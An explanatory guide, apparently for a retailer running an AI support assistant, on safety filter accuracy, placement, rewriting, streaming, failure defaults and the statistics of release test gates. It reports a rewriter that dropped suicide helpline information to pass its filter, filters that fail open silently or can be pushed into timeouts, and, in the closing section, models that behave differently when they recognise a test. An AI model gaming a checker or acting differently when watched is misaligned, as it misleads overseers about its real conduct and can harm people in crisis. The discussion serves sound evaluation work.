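| OpenAI Moderation | 88 / 78 | 95 / 86 | 46 / 40 |
| Lakera Guard | 82 / 73 | 89 / 77 | 30 / 38 |

On general harms and local topics, every service lost between 5 and 12 points outside English. Azure's drop is unsurprising, since none of the seven non-English languages is among the eight that Microsoft used to train and test the service, according to *Azure Content Safety*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai.

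Scores on local taboos were poor even in English, so translation can't be the main problem. The measure may explain part of the drop, since it tends to fall when a test set contains fewer harmful items, and Tasawong and colleagues counted ambiguous requests as safe. But they counted ambiguous replies as harmful, and average English scores for replies still fell by 21 points.

Annotators disagreed about whether some of the ambiguous items, such as criticism of Thailand's royal family, were safe. A well-calibrated filter would give such items middling scores, but the three filters that Tasawong and colleagues examined often rated them as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

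Telling a model to consider local norms helped only if it had already learned them. On requests in the regional languages about taboos, this instruction raised the score of SEA-LION, a model trained on large amounts of Southeast Asian text, by 7.3 points but lowered GPT-4o's by 1.5.

### Finance, medicine and law

Technical language can hide harm in English too. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding one could mislead a lender. A filter that doesn't recognize this meaning may not flag the request.

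Choi and colleagues built a test set of 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law, and trained their own filter, ExpGuard, on similar material. F1 scores, here out of 100, varied enormously:

| Filter | Requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Azure | 14.1 | 2.6 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 |

The near-zero scores probably have more to do with the categories the filters cover than with the wording of the requests. A service that checks for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm has no category for misleading a lender, even if the request is in plain words. On six public test sets of more general requests, OpenAI Moderation averaged 36.7 and Azure 48.1.

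ExpGuard had an advantage because its specialist training data came from the same process as the test. When Choi and colleagues retrained it without that data, its score on requests fell to 85.3, about the same as WildGuard's. There is also some doubt about the labels, because experts checked only the finance items, and those experts were the study's own co-authors with banking experience. Language models alone labelled the medical and legal items.

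### Can a model follow a platform's own rules?

The retailer's rules won't match any supplier's categories exactly. Majumdar and colleagues studied this mismatch using Bluesky's moderation policy and 4,000 posts, which they labelled themselves without professional moderators. Two of the researchers judged each post independently and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81.

Researchers gave general-purpose models either Bluesky's short descriptions of its labels (242 words) or fuller versions of the policy (up to about 3,000 words). Detailed rules on scope and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Bluesky's flags on these posts were all correct, but they covered only 12% of the posts that broke the rules. Only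 about 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke the rules, so a few different verdicts would noticeably change these figures.

Another 1,000 posts carried no label but closely resembled posts that Bluesky had labelled. Majumdar and colleagues judged that 34.6% of these broke the rules, and Gemini 3.5 flagged 87% of the rule-breaking posts.

Dedicated filters did worse than general-purpose models. On random posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in its prompt. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model that Meta made it from, scored 0.44. Shieldstral, a filter from Mistral designed to accept new policies, caught 96% of the violations but flagged 34% of all random posts.

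This seems to conflict with Ovalle and colleagues' finding that Iris beat general-purpose models. But Reflection trained and tested Iris on the same policy, while Llama Guard 4 was tested on a policy it hadn't been trained on. A dedicated filter is therefore probably the better choice if its categories match the retailer's rules; otherwise, a general-purpose model given the policy probably is.

Some disagreements came from the policy itself. Google's Gemma 4 often labelled posts "rude" that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 labelled safe, and the two models cited different rules. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in disputed cases, and their agreement was only fair (kappa of 0.27).

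### Speed, consistency and volume

Despite these errors, filters can check content much faster than human reviewers. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports an average of 58 milliseconds for a safety verdict, or 240 milliseconds if the model first looks up the relevant policy. The retailer could run a check this fast on every reply before the customer sees it. Gemma 4 was much slower, handling about 49 Bluesky posts a minute with the full policy, but at that rate it would still get through a million posts in about two weeks.

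Filters also make human review affordable. At two minutes each, the 24,400 flagged messages in the example above would take about 800 hours a month to review, which is work for five full-time staff. Reading every conversation would take about 200. However, the five reviewers would never see the 500 harmful messages that the filter passed.

With fixed software and settings, a trained classifier should give the same message the same score every time. Even the general-purpose models in Hu's study, which write their verdicts, had nearly the same error rates across three repeated runs. This consistency also means that a filter that misreads a common Tamil phrase will probably do so every time, and customers who write in Tamil will keep running into the same error.

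## Where should a filter act, and what should follow a flag?

A retailer that has chosen a filter still has to decide which text to run through it and what to do when it flags something. Microsoft offers four checkpoints for assistants that can use tools: the user's message, the model's proposed tool call, the data the tool returns, and the final reply. For harmful text, the main choice is whether to check the message, the reply, or both.

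Screening the customer's message saves computation, since the assistant doesn't have to answer a blocked message. But the filter has to predict whether the reply would be harmful. "My husband will kill me if this parcel is late" sounds violent but would almost certainly get a harmless answer. A filter on the reply checks the text the customer would see, but by then the assistant may already have issued a refund.

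Even a filter on the message can act too late. By default, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents starts input checks at the same time as the model to save time, so the model may already have run a tool when the flag arrives. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends finishing the check first if starting the main model is too costly or risky, which is probably the case for an assistant that can pay out money.

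### The Microsoft and Goodfire study

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, July 2026) compared these placements. The researchers work at Microsoft and at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Annotators wrote 1,250 English prompts involving hate, sex, violence or self-harm, ranging from harmless to severe. The researchers sent each one to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with no filter, had people label every prompt and reply, and then worked out what a customer would have seen if Microsoft's Azure filter had screened the prompts, the replies or both.

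They used two main measures, each a share of all conversations. Usefulness is the share that end with the user seeing a harmless, relevant reply, and Harmful Exposure is the share that end with the user seeing a harmful one. A refusal counts as useful if it addresses what the user asked, but a stock block message never counts.

| Filter on | Usefulness | Harmful Exposure | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
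| Nothing | 94.00% | 3.68% | 0% |
| Replies only | 85.68% | 2.40% | 9.60% |
| Prompts only | 47.84% | 1.28% | 49.76% |
| Both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 52.08% |

Screening prompts roughly halved Usefulness because the filter mostly replaced decent refusals or safe answers with a stock message. The filter was usually right about which prompts were harmful, as annotators had labelled 581 of the 622 it blocked as harmful. But the models handled most of these prompts well without it, and only 37 of the 618 harmful prompts led to a harmful reply.

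Placement mattered much less for harmless prompts. The filter blocked 26 of the 632 when it screened replies, 41 when it screened prompts and 65 when it did both. A retailer that is happy to send abusive customers a stock message can therefore ignore much of the gap in Usefulness. The gap matters more if the "harmful" prompt comes from someone thinking of suicide.

Screening replies had a different weakness. The filter missed 30 of the 46 harmful replies, a recall of 35%, and only 16 of its 120 flags were correct. Length may be part of the reason, because the filter is geared to short text and the replies averaged 205 words, against 19 for the prompts. A prompt filter can't fully make up for these misses, because nine of the harmful replies followed harmless prompts. One of those prompts was a sentence calling the thumbscrew an early modern torture instrument, which GPT-4 answered with an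 account of how it crushed fingers.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a team first set a ceiling on Harmful Exposure and then choose the most useful arrangement that stays within it. On this test, that means screening only replies if the ceiling is 2.40% or higher, only prompts if it is at least 1.28% but below 2.40%, and both if it is at least 0.96% but below 1.28%. No arrangement gets below 0.96%.

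These percentages won't apply to a shop, because the test was designed so that about half the prompts were harmful. The researchers also replayed two days of real traffic, 150,454 inputs, most of them safe. Dropping the input filter and keeping the reply filter cut wrongful blocks from 0.118% of conversations to 0.093%, while the harmful share of shown replies rose from 0.0785% to 0.0798%. At the retailer's volume, that would mean about 250 fewer wrongful blocks and 13 more harmful replies a month. The second figure is uncertain because it rests on a difference of about two replies in the sample. Privacy rules also barred staff from reading the traffic, so an automatic grader labelled it.

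**Replication on public data.** The researchers repeated the comparison with 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of chatbot messages, using replies from GPT-5, a different filter and language models as graders. The order was the same:

| Filter on | Usefulness | Harmful Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.79% | 1.33% |
| Replies only | 92.55% | 0.62% |
| Prompts only | 84.31% | 0.28% |
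| Both | 83.20% | 0.19% |

The gap between screening replies and screening prompts shrank from 38 points to 8, probably because only 13% of these prompts were toxic. About half of the prompts had been in the filter's training data, but the methods ranked in the same order on the rest.

Hu and colleagues don't recommend filtering only replies in every case. Both tests used single exchanges, not long conversations, and the main one was entirely in English. Both also used models that decline most harmful requests on their own, and a model that declines fewer would leave more for the filter to catch. Each test used the same filter for prompts and replies, so a filter built for long replies might change the result.

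### Rewriting instead of blocking

A team can also try to replace a flagged reply instead of blocking it. In the version that Hu and colleagues selected, small classifiers first classify the request by topic and by whether it calls for a safe rewrite or a refusal. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, then writes a new reply, and the original filter screens it once. If the filter flags the new reply too, the customer gets the block message.

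Rewriting flagged replies raised Usefulness from 85.68% to 95.04%. That is slightly higher than with no filter, because the rewriter also turned harmful replies into acceptable ones. Of the 120 flagged replies, 117 passed the filter after rewriting, and human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant. Harmful Exposure stayed at 2.40%, with the same 30 harmful replies shown, because rewriting starts only after a flag and can't repair a reply that the filter missed. On the public data, Usefulness rose to 95.99%, again with no change in the harmful replies shown.

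The classifiers sent 83 of the 120 flagged replies down the refusal route, so much of this "rewriting" was refusal. One of the flagged replies answered the claim that Hindus are less intelligent than other people. It was harmless and explained why the claim is false. Its replacement cited a policy against stereotypes and suggested discussing education outcomes instead. Both versions count as useful, so the measure doesn't reflect the loss.

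More seriously, some rewritten replies on subjects close to self-harm left out a helpline or other crisis information that the original had included. The researchers' records don't show how often this happened. In the public version of the system, they tuned the rewriter's instructions with a score that gave 60% of its weight to passing the filter. Information about a suicide helpline mentions suicide, so leaving it out may have been an easy way to pass.

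The retailer would probably do better to exempt such conversations from rewriting. It could send a fixed, human-written message that lists a helpline, and alert a member of staff.

**Passing a case to a person** also suits actions that can wait. OpenAI's toolkit can pause before a sensitive tool call, save the conversation's state and resume once somebody approves or rejects the call. A customer may accept an hour's wait for a $400 refund, but not for an answer about opening times. Volume limits this option too, because reviewing the 24,400 monthly flags in the earlier example would occupy five people full-time.

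A flag can also have no immediate effect. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes an inspect-only mode, in which the company's filter examines traffic without blocking it. The retailer could run a new filter in this mode for a few weeks and count the false alarms before they affect any customers.

### RAIL Guard's repair loop

Several rewrites might help more than one. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested a system that scores a reply, revises it and scores it again, up to three times. They work for Responsible AI Labs, which develops the system. The system scores each reply from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, such as safety, privacy and reliability. Of 4,276 replies from four commercial models, 426 scored below 7 overall, and the researchers tried to repair these in three ways. "Convergence" is the share that reached the passing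 mark. GPT-5.2 rated utility from 1 to 5, and the original replies averaged 4.70.

| Method | Convergence, eight qualities | Convergence, five qualities | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with no feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Same model revises, with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Safety-tuned model rewrites, with feedback | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The safety-tuned rewriter's replies almost always met the target but were 22.3% less useful than the originals. When the original model revised its own replies, they remained as useful but met the target much less often.

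The five-quality column leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity, which between 82% and 93% of all replies failed. Verma and colleagues conclude that rewriting can't fix these faults and that the system itself has to change. The criteria may partly explain these failure rates, though, since a two-line answer about a returns label has little need to cite sources or offer several perspectives.

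The 96.9% also needs caution because the rewriter worked from the product's own feedback, and the product then graded the result. Verma and colleagues had not checked the product's scores against human judgement. When the same model revised its own replies, feedback did not improve the average final score, which was 6.71, against 6.72 for plain retries. Of the 169 replies that the model failed to repair with feedback, 21 ended up worse than they started. The feedback loop may not be worth building for a support assistant, since plain retries fixed 21 of the 22 failing customer-support replies.

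Verma and colleagues also tested tool calls, with 400 scenarios for each of the four models. Without a guardrail, the rate of unsafe calls was 10.6%. Checking each proposed call before it ran reduced the rate to 7.7%, and letting the model revise a blocked plan reduced it to 7.1%, a third below the starting rate. The models completed about as many tasks as before. But checking only the model's text reduced the rate to 8.1%, and the difference between the results of checking text and checking calls could easily be chance. A rate of 7.1% is far too high for an assistant that handles money, so the retailer would still need its coded refund limit.

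### Delay and streaming

Every check in the request's path adds delay. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production filter with a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls. To meet that target, the filter writes a one-word verdict, and the system rejects any prompt over a set length without checking it. Those prompts made up 2.1% of production traffic. At the retailer's volume, that would be 21,000 refusals a month, more than all the false alarms in the earlier example. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), reasoning before the verdict cut a filter's throughput from 15 items a second to 1.5.

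Checking replies poses a further problem because most chat products stream them, showing the text as the model writes it. If the filter has to approve the whole reply first, the customer sees nothing until the model has finished. The model in tests for *ADTGuard* (2026) took about 19 milliseconds per token, so a 300-word reply of some 400 tokens would take about 7.5 seconds.

One compromise is to release the reply in chunks. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* suggests chunks of 128 to 256 tokens, each checked together with about 50 tokens from the previous chunk. With 200-token chunks, the customer in this example would wait just under four seconds for the first words. Smaller chunks arrive sooner, but the filter may miss harm that only becomes clear when several are read together.

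Another option is to show the text immediately and check it in the background. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that harmful text may then appear briefly before the check triggers. Removing an insult after a second may be good enough, but a stranger's address has already been disclosed once a customer sees it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* adds that the background mode of Amazon's filter can't mask personal data. The retailer should therefore hold back any text that might contain an address, even if it streams the rest.

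Newer filters run while the model writes. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a filter that scores each token while the model produces the next, so it adds delay only if it is slower than the model. It needed about 24 milliseconds per token when handling 64 replies at once, which would slow a model that takes 19 milliseconds. *ADTGuard* measured the delay for a similar filter directly. The first token arrived after 127 milliseconds instead of 104, and a reply of 1,024 tokens took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3.

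A filter that sees only part of a reply also has to predict how the reply will end. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) generates many possible continuations of each partial reply and trains a filter to predict how harmful they would be on average. The filter reached an F1 of 81.9 out of 100 on streamed replies and 88.2 on complete user messages, but replies may be harder to judge than user messages even when complete.

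### When the filter itself fails

Filters sometimes crash or take too long. A system that then lets traffic through unchecked fails open, and one that stops it fails closed.

Whether a request goes through when the filter fails often depends on a default that the customer didn't choose. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that if the Azure filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. The response carries the usual success code, with an error message in a field that the retailer's software has to check. Google's platform for Gemini models also skips the Model Armor filter if it is unreachable or returns an error. For another product that uses the same filter, Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API* lists failing closed as the default. The name of a mode can also be unclear. In OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrails library, "fail-safe" mode means continuing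 without the check, and a team has to turn on a stricter mode to get an error instead.

Suppose the retailer's filter is unavailable for 0.1% of the month, affecting 1,000 conversations, and 0.5% of messages are harmful. Failing open would let about five harmful messages through unchecked. Failing closed would turn away 1,000 customers, 995 of them harmless. Failing open looks reasonable for an abuse filter if outages are random, but someone could cause them deliberately by sending very long messages that push the filter past its time limit.

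For payments and personal data, the retailer should fail closed, since one wrong refund or leaked address does more harm than a delayed answer. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI likewise tells developers to stop an action if its review times out. The retailer can also fail partly closed by letting the assistant answer questions during an outage but not issue refunds.

Either way, someone has to find out that the filter failed. For some connections between models and Google's own tools, Google Cloud skips Model Armor where the filter isn't available in the same jurisdiction, and writes no error or log. The retailer can still detect such gaps by comparing how many conversations it handled with how many have filter verdicts. If the totals are 1,000,000 and 990,000, then 10,000 conversations went unchecked.

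## What does passing a test suite show about a new version?

A release gate has to find faults before a new version goes live, whereas guardrails deal with them during live conversations. Passing the test suite shows that the new version met the team's criteria on the inputs in the test set. A pass is stronger evidence about next month's million conversations if the team ran many cases and those cases closely resemble what customers write.

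### Building the gate

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested two public-facing chatbots before launch. Most publicly available safety tests cover a language model on its own. GovTech tested the complete application, because the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the guardrails can each make it more or less safe.

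The work begins with listing the application's own risks. Goh and colleagues recommend drawing on published lists, asking how each risk would show up in the product, and having legal, product, technical and compliance staff review the result. In their example, an aerospace parts maker may worry much more about false technical details than about hateful content. GovTech's list covers undesirable content (such as insults), specialised advice on law, money or medicine, and political content, since a government chatbot shouldn't take sides. The retailer's list would include excessive refunds, leaked addresses, invented return terms and abusive replies.

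Each test prompt should target one risk in clear wording, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. "How to beat someone" is a poor test for violence because it could be about winning a game. Goh and colleagues also vary the form and difficulty of the prompts, and write some in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. GovTech ended up with 1,600 basic prompts, which it combined with templates for known attacks to make 33,600 harder ones. These prompts all test misuse, so a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score. The retailer therefore needs ordinary refund cases too.

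The test software sends each prompt to the complete application through a single interface and records the reply. The retailer would connect the application to a dummy payment system and run both the old and new versions to tell new faults from long-standing ones.

Grading is harder than running the tests, partly because a safety classifier doesn't account for the application's own rules. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot whose owner wants it to avoid discussing self-harm. A kind, harmless reply about self-harm would break that rule but pass the classifier. GovTech instead checked whether its chatbots had refused, and found that LLM judges detected refusals best. Because a judge's mistakes directly affect the score, Goh and colleagues advise checking the judge against human labels.

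The last step is to compare the results with a threshold. Goh and colleagues set no general pass mark. They suggest treating the first results as a baseline and having people read the failures to decide whether they are tolerable. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), on a Singapore-led project that paired 17 companies using generative AI with 16 testing firms, likewise found that the acceptable error depends on the use, and is lower in a clinic than in customer service. The retailer's gate might look like this:

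| Measure | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Refunds above $100 without staff approval | None |
| Replies containing another customer's data | None |
| Clear explanation of the outcome | At least 95% of cases |
| Correct answers about returns | No worse than the old version |

If the new version meets all four conditions, the pipeline releases it to the first 1% of customers. Otherwise the pipeline blocks it and somebody reads the failed cases. Sometimes the test is wrong, for example because the returns policy changed last week and nobody updated the expected answer.

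GovTech's experience is encouraging but limited evidence that such gates work. Goh and colleagues report that the tests exposed risks early enough for developers to address them, but they published no scores and no comparison of the test results with the chatbots' behaviour after launch.

Several open tools automate parts of this process. Garak probes applications for security weaknesses, and Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a general framework for writing and running tests. Moonshot, from the AI Verify Foundation, includes tests based on the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines that the Singapore regulator IMDA published in January. According to the foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user picks a risk such as data disclosure, chooses the number of prompts and gets a grade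 from A to E. GovTech's *Litmus* runs safety tests inside a release pipeline, though the agency still labels it a proof of concept.

### Zero failures in 300 tests

Suppose the retailer draws 300 past conversations at random, and the new version handles every one correctly. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

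p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

So the retailer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit as 3/n after n tests without a failure. At one million conversations a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 faulty conversations.

The limit falls slowly as the number of tests grows. The retailer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that no more than 100 conversations a month will go wrong. Grading them by hand at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours. An A from Moonshot after only 20 prompts without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

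A gate that requires 300 passes out of 300 satisfies Alenezi's definition of statistical soundness at δ = 0.05, provided that "unacceptable" means a failure rate of 1% or more. But a good version that fails once in 1,000 conversations would have a 26% chance of failing at least one of the 300 tests and being blocked.

Tests therefore can't replace the coded refund limit, because no affordable number of test conversations could give as much confidence in the model.

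### Has the new version got worse?

The retailer often needs to know whether a change made the assistant worse, even if both versions are imperfect. Suppose the old version fails in 2% of conversations and the new one in 3%. That extra percentage point means another 10,000 faulty conversations a month, but it is hard to detect. If the team tests each version on its own random sample, the number of cases needed per version is roughly

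n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of raising an alarm when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of this size. With rates of 2% and 3%, n is about 3,800.

With 500 cases per version, the test would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the difference. A gate that blocks a release only if it is significantly worse would usually let this one through, and the team might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. A stricter gate allows a release only if the results rule out a worsening of more than a chosen margin, such as half a percentage point.

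Running both versions on the same cases can make the comparison much more sensitive. Some cases are hard for any version and others are easy, and a paired comparison removes this variation by looking only at cases where the two versions differ. Here are made-up results for 1,000 cases:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 966 | 14 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 16 |

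The old version failed 20 cases and the new one 30, so the rates are again 2% and 3%. McNemar's test leaves out the 982 cases on which the versions agree. Of the other 18, the new version broke 14 and fixed 4. If the versions were equally good, each of these 18 cases would be as likely to be a fix as a break. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would then happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so the team has reasonable evidence that the new version is worse. If the team had treated the results as two separate samples, that figure would have been 15%, and most teams would have dismissed the difference as noise.

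With this pattern of disagreement, the retailer would need about 1,400 cases for 80% power instead of 3,800 per version. Developers can also start their investigation with the 14 broken cases.

Pairing helps less when the model's failures are random. If every conversation had the same small chance of going wrong, the two versions would fail on unrelated cases and pairing would barely help. The retailer can check for this by running the old version twice on the same cases. If many cases change from pass to fail between runs, a single run of each case is too noisy for a good comparison.

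### Twenty gates at once

A pipeline may test separately for refund errors, leaked data, abusive language, invented policies and so on. Each test can raise a false alarm, and these add up. If a sound version faces 20 independent gates and each has a 5% chance of blocking it wrongly, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The true figure will usually be lower because gates that share test cases tend to fail together. But a team whose good releases fail this often will probably start ignoring the gates.

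One remedy is to divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among the 20 gates, giving each 0.25%, so that the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5%. This makes real faults harder to detect. Telling a 2% failure rate from a 3% one in separate samples, with 80% power, would take nearly 7,300 cases per version.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of safety tests, uses a less severe correction called the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. A team ranks its m results from lowest to highest p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. It finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and treats the results up to that rank as real. On average, no more than 5% of the alarms should be false if the tests are independent. The study applied the correction to its main comparisons and treated the others as exploratory.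 A retailer could similarly let a few measures block a release and have a person look at the rest.

Neither correction is appropriate for a condition such as "no refund above $100 without approval". A single confirmed breach proves that the fault exists, so there is no need to test whether a difference arose by chance.

Rerunning a failed gate until it passes makes it more likely that an unacceptable version will get through. Suppose such a version has a 5% chance of passing each run, and the runs are independent. Its chance of passing at least once in ten runs is about 40%. The team should decide in advance how many runs to do and count all of them.

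### Running each case more than once

Repeated runs are useful if the team plans them, but they can't replace new cases. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) explain why by distinguishing benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of test items, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the similar items that could have been in the set. The retailer needs generalised accuracy for a release decision, because its customers' inputs will differ from the test cases.

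Suppose a version passes 90% of the time on 300 cases. There are two extreme ways this could happen, and they lead to different margins of error for generalised accuracy, at 95% confidence:

| | One run per case | Five runs per case |
|---|---|---|
| The same 30 cases always fail | ±3.4 points | ±3.4 points |
| Every case fails one time in ten | ±3.4 points | ±1.5 points |

If the same 30 of 300 test cases fail every time, running them again adds no information. Accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 90%, but the team is still just as uncertain about what share of other customer questions would fail. If every case instead fails at random one time in ten, running the 300 cases five times each is as informative as running 1,500 separate cases once.

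Real results fall between these extremes. NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of AI 800-3, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set had questions about simple tables of data, and the other had questions about whether arguments were logically valid. The models' results on each question were more consistent in the table set than in the logic set, but their performance varied more from one question to another.

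If a team runs 60 cases five times each and sees no failures, it has 300 passes but only 60 different cases. By the rule of three, up to about 5% of customers' questions could still be of a kind that fails every time. With 300 separate cases, that limit would be 1%.

Keller and colleagues separate the two kinds of variation with generalised linear mixed models. In the simplest form of such a model,

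log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty,

where p is the chance that a language model gets an item right, ability belongs to the language model and difficulty belongs to the item. In an evaluation of 22 language models on three public test sets, this approach gave narrower margins for generalised accuracy than averaging did, though it relies on more assumptions. On one set of science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the labels that the question writers had given. The retailer's staff may be equally poor at guessing which cases are hard for the assistant.

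Five runs per task may be enough for many purposes. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a method that fits a single statistical model to the success rates of all the tasks, so that the estimate for each task also draws on the results of the others. Its estimates from five runs per task closely matched a reference based on 80. The method can also estimate how much performance depends on a prompt's wording, by modeling different wordings in place of different tasks.

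### NIST's draft and the case for reliability

In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of broader guidance on automated tests of language models. The draft covers choosing objectives and tests, running them, and analysing and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary, and lists companies that deploy AI among the intended readers.

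According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends that teams write down what they want to measure, how they will use the results, and whether each test measures the thing directly or only something related to it. It also recommends testing under conditions that resemble real use, reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, and limiting claims to what the test covered. Automated tests, according to the draft, work best for structured tasks with answers that software can verify, and less well for subjective ones. The retailer's automated tests would therefore be better suited to checking refund amounts than judging whether an apology sounds sincere.

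The comment period closed on March 31, but NIST's listed updates in early December did not include a final version. In August, NIST issued another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own objectives.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft concentrates too much on accuracy. It draws on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 test runs and five runs per task. The researchers measured whether an AI agent behaves the same way each time, copes with changed conditions, and can tell when it is likely to fail. They also measured how much harm its failures do.

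Two versions with the same accuracy can need different treatment. If one always fails on orders with two delivery addresses, the retailer can fix that fault or send such orders to staff. When the failures fall on different orders each time, the retailer has no obvious fault to fix or group of orders to divert. The Princeton researchers also found that agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a timed-out connection, but failed when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. A retailer could test for this by wording each important test case in several ways.

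Accuracy also counts every failure equally, so a reply in the wrong format lowers the score as much as a refund to the wrong person. On τ-bench, a public test in which agents handle customer-service requests, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common type of violation for every model. The researchers found these violations by using a language model to check full conversation records against a list of rules. They recommend reporting the worst outcomes as well as the average.

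Among models released from early 2024 to late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they used a small set of tests. Newer models may be more reliable, but a retailer that switches to a more accurate model still has reason to rerun its consistency tests.

Errors in the tests affected these measures too. τ-bench contained some wrong answer keys, so an agent that was right and confident could look overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty cases, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own failures.

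### When a pass doesn't carry over

The limits calculated above assume that the test cases are a random sample of what customers will write, which they usually aren't. Most teams write cases for problems they already thought of. GovTech chose its prompts to be difficult, so its scores don't estimate how often an ordinary conversation goes wrong.

Suppose 3% of the retailer's customers write in Spanish and none of its test cases are in Spanish. The new version could fail in all 30,000 of those conversations a month and still pass the gate with a perfect score. A random sample of 300 conversations would contain about nine in Spanish, which is enough to reveal a total failure but not a 5% failure rate. The retailer needs a separate sample for each group that matters, large enough to draw a conclusion about that group. It also needs to test long conversations, which GovTech's framework did not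 yet cover in 2025.

The application may also change after the test. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes an evaluation of a chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport, during which the platform was upgraded. Results from before an upgrade apply to a version that customers no longer use.

A model may also score higher on a public test's questions than on new ones if its training data included them. Researchers call this contamination, and keeping the questions private reduces it. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST's new testing programme will grade models on exclusive data. The retailer's own test cases are less likely to leak, although the retailer sends them to the model's supplier every time it runs them.

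A team can also spoil private cases by using them too often. If a developer rewrites the prompt until all 300 cases pass, the final score shows how well the prompt fits those cases. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. It recommends tuning on one set of items and running the final test on another that the team hasn't looked at. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

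For a small test set, that split holds back too few cases for a safety decision. If the retailer has 500 cases and holds back 125, a perfect result on those 125 is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.4%. The guidance acknowledges that the number of cases held back matters more than the percentage. The retailer could instead tune on 100 cases and hold back 400. It would need to replace some of the 400 from time to time, because developers learn something about them from each failed release.

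### When a model recognises the test

Models may behave differently when something in the input suggests they are being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats this as a threat to the validity of test results, because real conversations are unlikely to contain the same clues. It advises teams to report when a model writes in its reasoning that it is probably in a test, and to discuss how this could have affected the results. But a model can respond to the clues without mentioning them, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure how often that happens.

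The retailer's tests could easily contain such clues. The customer may be called Test User, the order number may be 12345, and every message may be a full paragraph with perfect spelling. An assistant that applies the refund rules strictly in these conversations might be more lenient with a real customer who sends short, angry messages from a phone. Test cases based on real conversations, with personal details replaced by realistic invented ones, would give fewer clues.

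The retailer can also compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in a shadow deployment. Suppose the new version offers refunds in 4% of test conversations about late parcels and 9% of comparable live ones. One possible reason is that the model recognises the tests, but the customers' circumstances may also differ, so somebody would have to read the conversations. Even close agreement wouldn't rule out a change in behaviour in a rare situation that neither set contained.

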